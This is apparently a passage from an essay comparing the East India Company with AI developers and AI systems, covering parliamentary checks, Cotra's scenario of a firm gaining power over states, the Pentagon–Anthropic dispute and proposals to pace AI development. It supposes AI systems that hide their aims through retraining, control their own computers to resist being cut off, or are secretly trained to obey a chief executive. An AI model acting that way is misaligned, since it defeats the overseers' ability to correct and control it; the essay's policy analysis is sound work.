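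Human employees also restrain the people above them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that soldiers and civil servants check an American president because their values and interests differ from his, and that AI subordinates might not provide that check. The private interests of the Company's staff made it hard for the directors to use the Company as a single weapon, but they also led officials into wars that the directors had not ordered.

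The Company's monopoly, property and dividends depended on English law, so Parliament could take them away with an Act. An AI system has no charter for a legislature to revoke. Parliament or Congress could ban the system, but the ban would apply to the people running it, and would restrain the system only while those people could still turn it off.

The Company also needed British money and ships. It accepted regulation in 1773 because it had run out of cash in London, and the Royal Navy carried Clive's troops to Bengal. An AI system needs chips, electricity and buildings that somebody has to pay for. This dependence is the closest match between the two, but it can fade. By the early nineteenth century the Company was borrowing mostly in India, so a refusal to lend in London would have threatened its dividend more than its ability to fight wars. An AI system that earned its own money, or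 controlled the computers it ran on, would likewise be harder to cut off.

Finally, the Company's soldiers could change employer, and most did when Parliament transferred them to the Queen. AI systems would be easier to transfer in one way, because a trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a government that seized the file could copy and retrain it. But a system that hid its aims might keep them through the retraining, and an offer of pay or a pension would not matter to it.

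### An AI developer as the Company

The firms that build AI have human staff, investors and bank accounts, so most of the old restraints apply to them. But Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks their power rivals the Company's. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), he argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or rich and poor countries. The research behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but in 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked.

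Chesterman writes that the Company "controlled half of global trade" in the early nineteenth century, but that estimate is almost certainly far too high. Dalrymple's figure of three-quarters covers only shipping between Europe and Asia, and most of Europe's overseas trade crossed the Atlantic. Chesterman accepts that technology firms lack the Company's economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

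He is more persuasive on why nobody restrains these firms. Users have an interest in restraining them but no leverage, and the firms could restrain themselves but have no interest in doing so if it would cut their profits. Taxpayers in Bengal were in the same position as users, with every reason to restrain the Company but no vote in Parliament. Whether users have such a vote today depends on where they live, since someone in Ohio who dislikes what an American developer is doing can vote for a different Congress and someone in Lagos cannot.

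Chesterman also cites a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is obvious, control has become difficult and expensive. The Company's history fits this pattern well. In 1698 Parliament could give the Company's trade to a rival, but nobody had reason to expect the conquest of Bengal. By 1773 the abuses were well known, but the Treasury could not afford to let the Company fail.

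Checks inside a firm may also fail. In November 2023 the non-profit board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the board was replaced. Similarly, when the Company's directors tried to recall Hastings, the shareholders overruled them, though the directors kept their seats.

None of this would let a firm defy a state by force. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how a firm might gain that ability. She starts from the idea that police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Similarly, as AI improves at hacking, fraud, propaganda and killing, governments will need AI to protect people from it. The leading developers have been within a few months of one another for the past few years, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap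 in ability.

At that point, only the leading firm's AI could protect anyone from that firm's AI. The police and armed forces would have to rely on it, even if the firm had secretly trained it to obey the chief executive. Alternatively, the firm might keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

The arrangement Cotra fears is very like a subsidiary alliance, though she doesn't mention the Company. Under such an alliance, the Company's troops could protect a ruler from everyone except the Company. The ruler knew who gave the troops their orders, whereas a government might not know that its AI obeyed someone else. But the United States starts with far more force than any nawab had. It can also change supplier as long as several firms have AI that is roughly equally good. According to DT Next, the Pentagon had given AI contracts to OpenAI,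 Google and Elon Musk's xAI as well as Anthropic. So Cotra's conclusion depends heavily on one firm getting far ahead of the others.

Cotra rejects deliberately keeping several firms evenly matched, because it would be hard to arrange and a close race leaves less time for safety work. She is interested in two other rules. One would make developers sell to anyone the models they use internally. Indian rulers had something like this in the late eighteenth century, when they could hire European officers and buy European guns. They still lost, because the Company had Bengal's revenue. Similarly, a developer that sold its best AI might still have far more computing power to run it on than its customers did. The rule would help more against secrecy, since everyone would at least know what the best systems could do.

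Cotra's other rule would require developers to train their models to obey the law rather than the developer, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. She says an outsider would have to verify compliance with both rules. The Company's experience with its captains' oaths and bonds supports her view.

A reader replied to Cotra that a government would more likely nationalise the AI firms, partly or completely. The executive branch might then decide which aims developers gave their systems and when they released them. This worried the reader too, because it would concentrate power in a different place. What happened in 1858 supports this concern, since Britain took over the Company's army, taxes and territory intact and still gave Indians no vote in how it used them.

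### What a government can do to a developer

Britain had several ways to put pressure on the Company, and the United States has only rough equivalents.

| Britain and the Company | The United States and an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Parliament could let the monopoly lapse when its term ended | Developers have no charter to renew |
| Parliament lent money in 1773 on condition that the Company accepted regulation | The government can stop buying a developer's products |
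| Ministers could read the Company's letters from India after 1773, and rewrite its replies after 1784 | Anthropic has voluntarily let in outside evaluators |
| Parliament took over the Company's army and territory in 1858 | Congress could nationalise a developer |

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what a government can do as a customer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its dates from a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term. The company refused, and on 3 March he formally declared its AI, Claude, a risk to the department's supply chain. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

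During the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different law, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would grant the rehearing.

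Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing military work. Rulers who had Company troops in their capitals had good reason to fear something similar. But the Pentagon feared that the AI would do too little, so the case is poor evidence that a government will restrain a developer. The punishment was also limited. Anthropic lost a customer but kept its models and computers, and it sold shares to the public during the case.

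When the American government turned to safety, it asked for very little. On 29 September President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

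Some developers have proposed stronger controls. In its June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic said the government should be able to block the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with a plan OpenAI published eight days earlier, under which an evaluator could not stop a release. The difference resembles the one between a government that could only read the Company's letters and one that could rewrite them. But a power to block releases would not cover a system that a firm kept for itself, which is one of the dangers Cotra describes.

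Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside the firms. It would also give the government power to block risky training and limit how quickly AI could help build better AI. He opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

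If Congress passed such a law, the government could act before a dangerous system existed. Parliament had no comparable power over the Company in 1757, since news of Plassey reached London months after the battle. But Pitt's Act later required permission for most wars, and ministers often gave it or accepted the results. A government that wanted a more powerful AI for its own army might likewise permit risky training or accept the results.

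Amodei's critics also ask whether a developer should design its own restraints. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he points out that Anthropic is winning that race, and he does not want the industry to regulate itself. Parliament had a similar suspicion in 1772, when it stopped the directors from sending their own commission to reform Bengal. Unlike the directors, who were trying to avoid a law, Amodei is asking for one, though a firm that helps write the law may still get one that suits it.

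### Eighty-five years

Parliament began regulating the Company in 1773 and replaced it 85 years later, in 1858. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A fair comparison has to account for how fast the Company was growing.

The Company's army doubled about every fourteen years between 1763 and 1805, and its revenue doubled about every twenty-five years between the 1760s and 1818. Parliament reviewed the Company every twenty years, so between reviews its revenue slightly less than doubled and its army almost tripled. There is no agreed single measure of how powerful an AI system is, but if there were one and it doubled every year, Congress would have to return to the subject every ten to eighteen months to keep up as well as Parliament did.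 That schedule is possible, since legislatures pass budgets about that often. But it would only match Parliament's record, and the Company conquered most of India between one review and another.

Anthropic has begun to slow down slightly on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model more capable than any before, it will not use that model in research to improve later ones. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the company's own wait could get longer.

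The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's offer to slow down is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that once AI was improving itself, it would need six more generations to reach a critical level. A wait of 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between twelve and eighteen months. The Company's directors sometimes needed longer than that to send one question to Calcutta and receive the answer.

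An optimist can answer that Georgian Britain is a poor guide to what a modern state can do in a year. Britain took no census until 1801, and London had no professional police force until 1829. Ministers who wanted to know what was happening in Bengal had to wait for a ship. American officials can telephone a developer's chief executive and send inspectors within a day. Many of the data centres are in the United States, and no developer has an army to defend them. The government can also use AI to help it read a firm's records, while Burke's committees spent years reading the Company's records by hand.

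The argument is a strong answer to the fear that a developer will behave like the Company, at least while the government can still do without that developer's AI. Distance was the Company's best protection, and an American developer doesn't have that protection from Washington. But officials also need to understand what they find. Burke complained that MPs could not follow the Company's records, and Chesterman describes government lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned" by those of technology firms. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's plan needed to work did not exist yet, including the institutions that would make the assessments.

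Stronger states do less to address the fear that an AI system will behave like the Company. In 1770 the directors did not know what their council in Calcutta was doing about the famine, but the council knew and had written much of it down. An inspector at a data centre today can question the people who built the system, but the builders cannot yet reliably predict what it will do.
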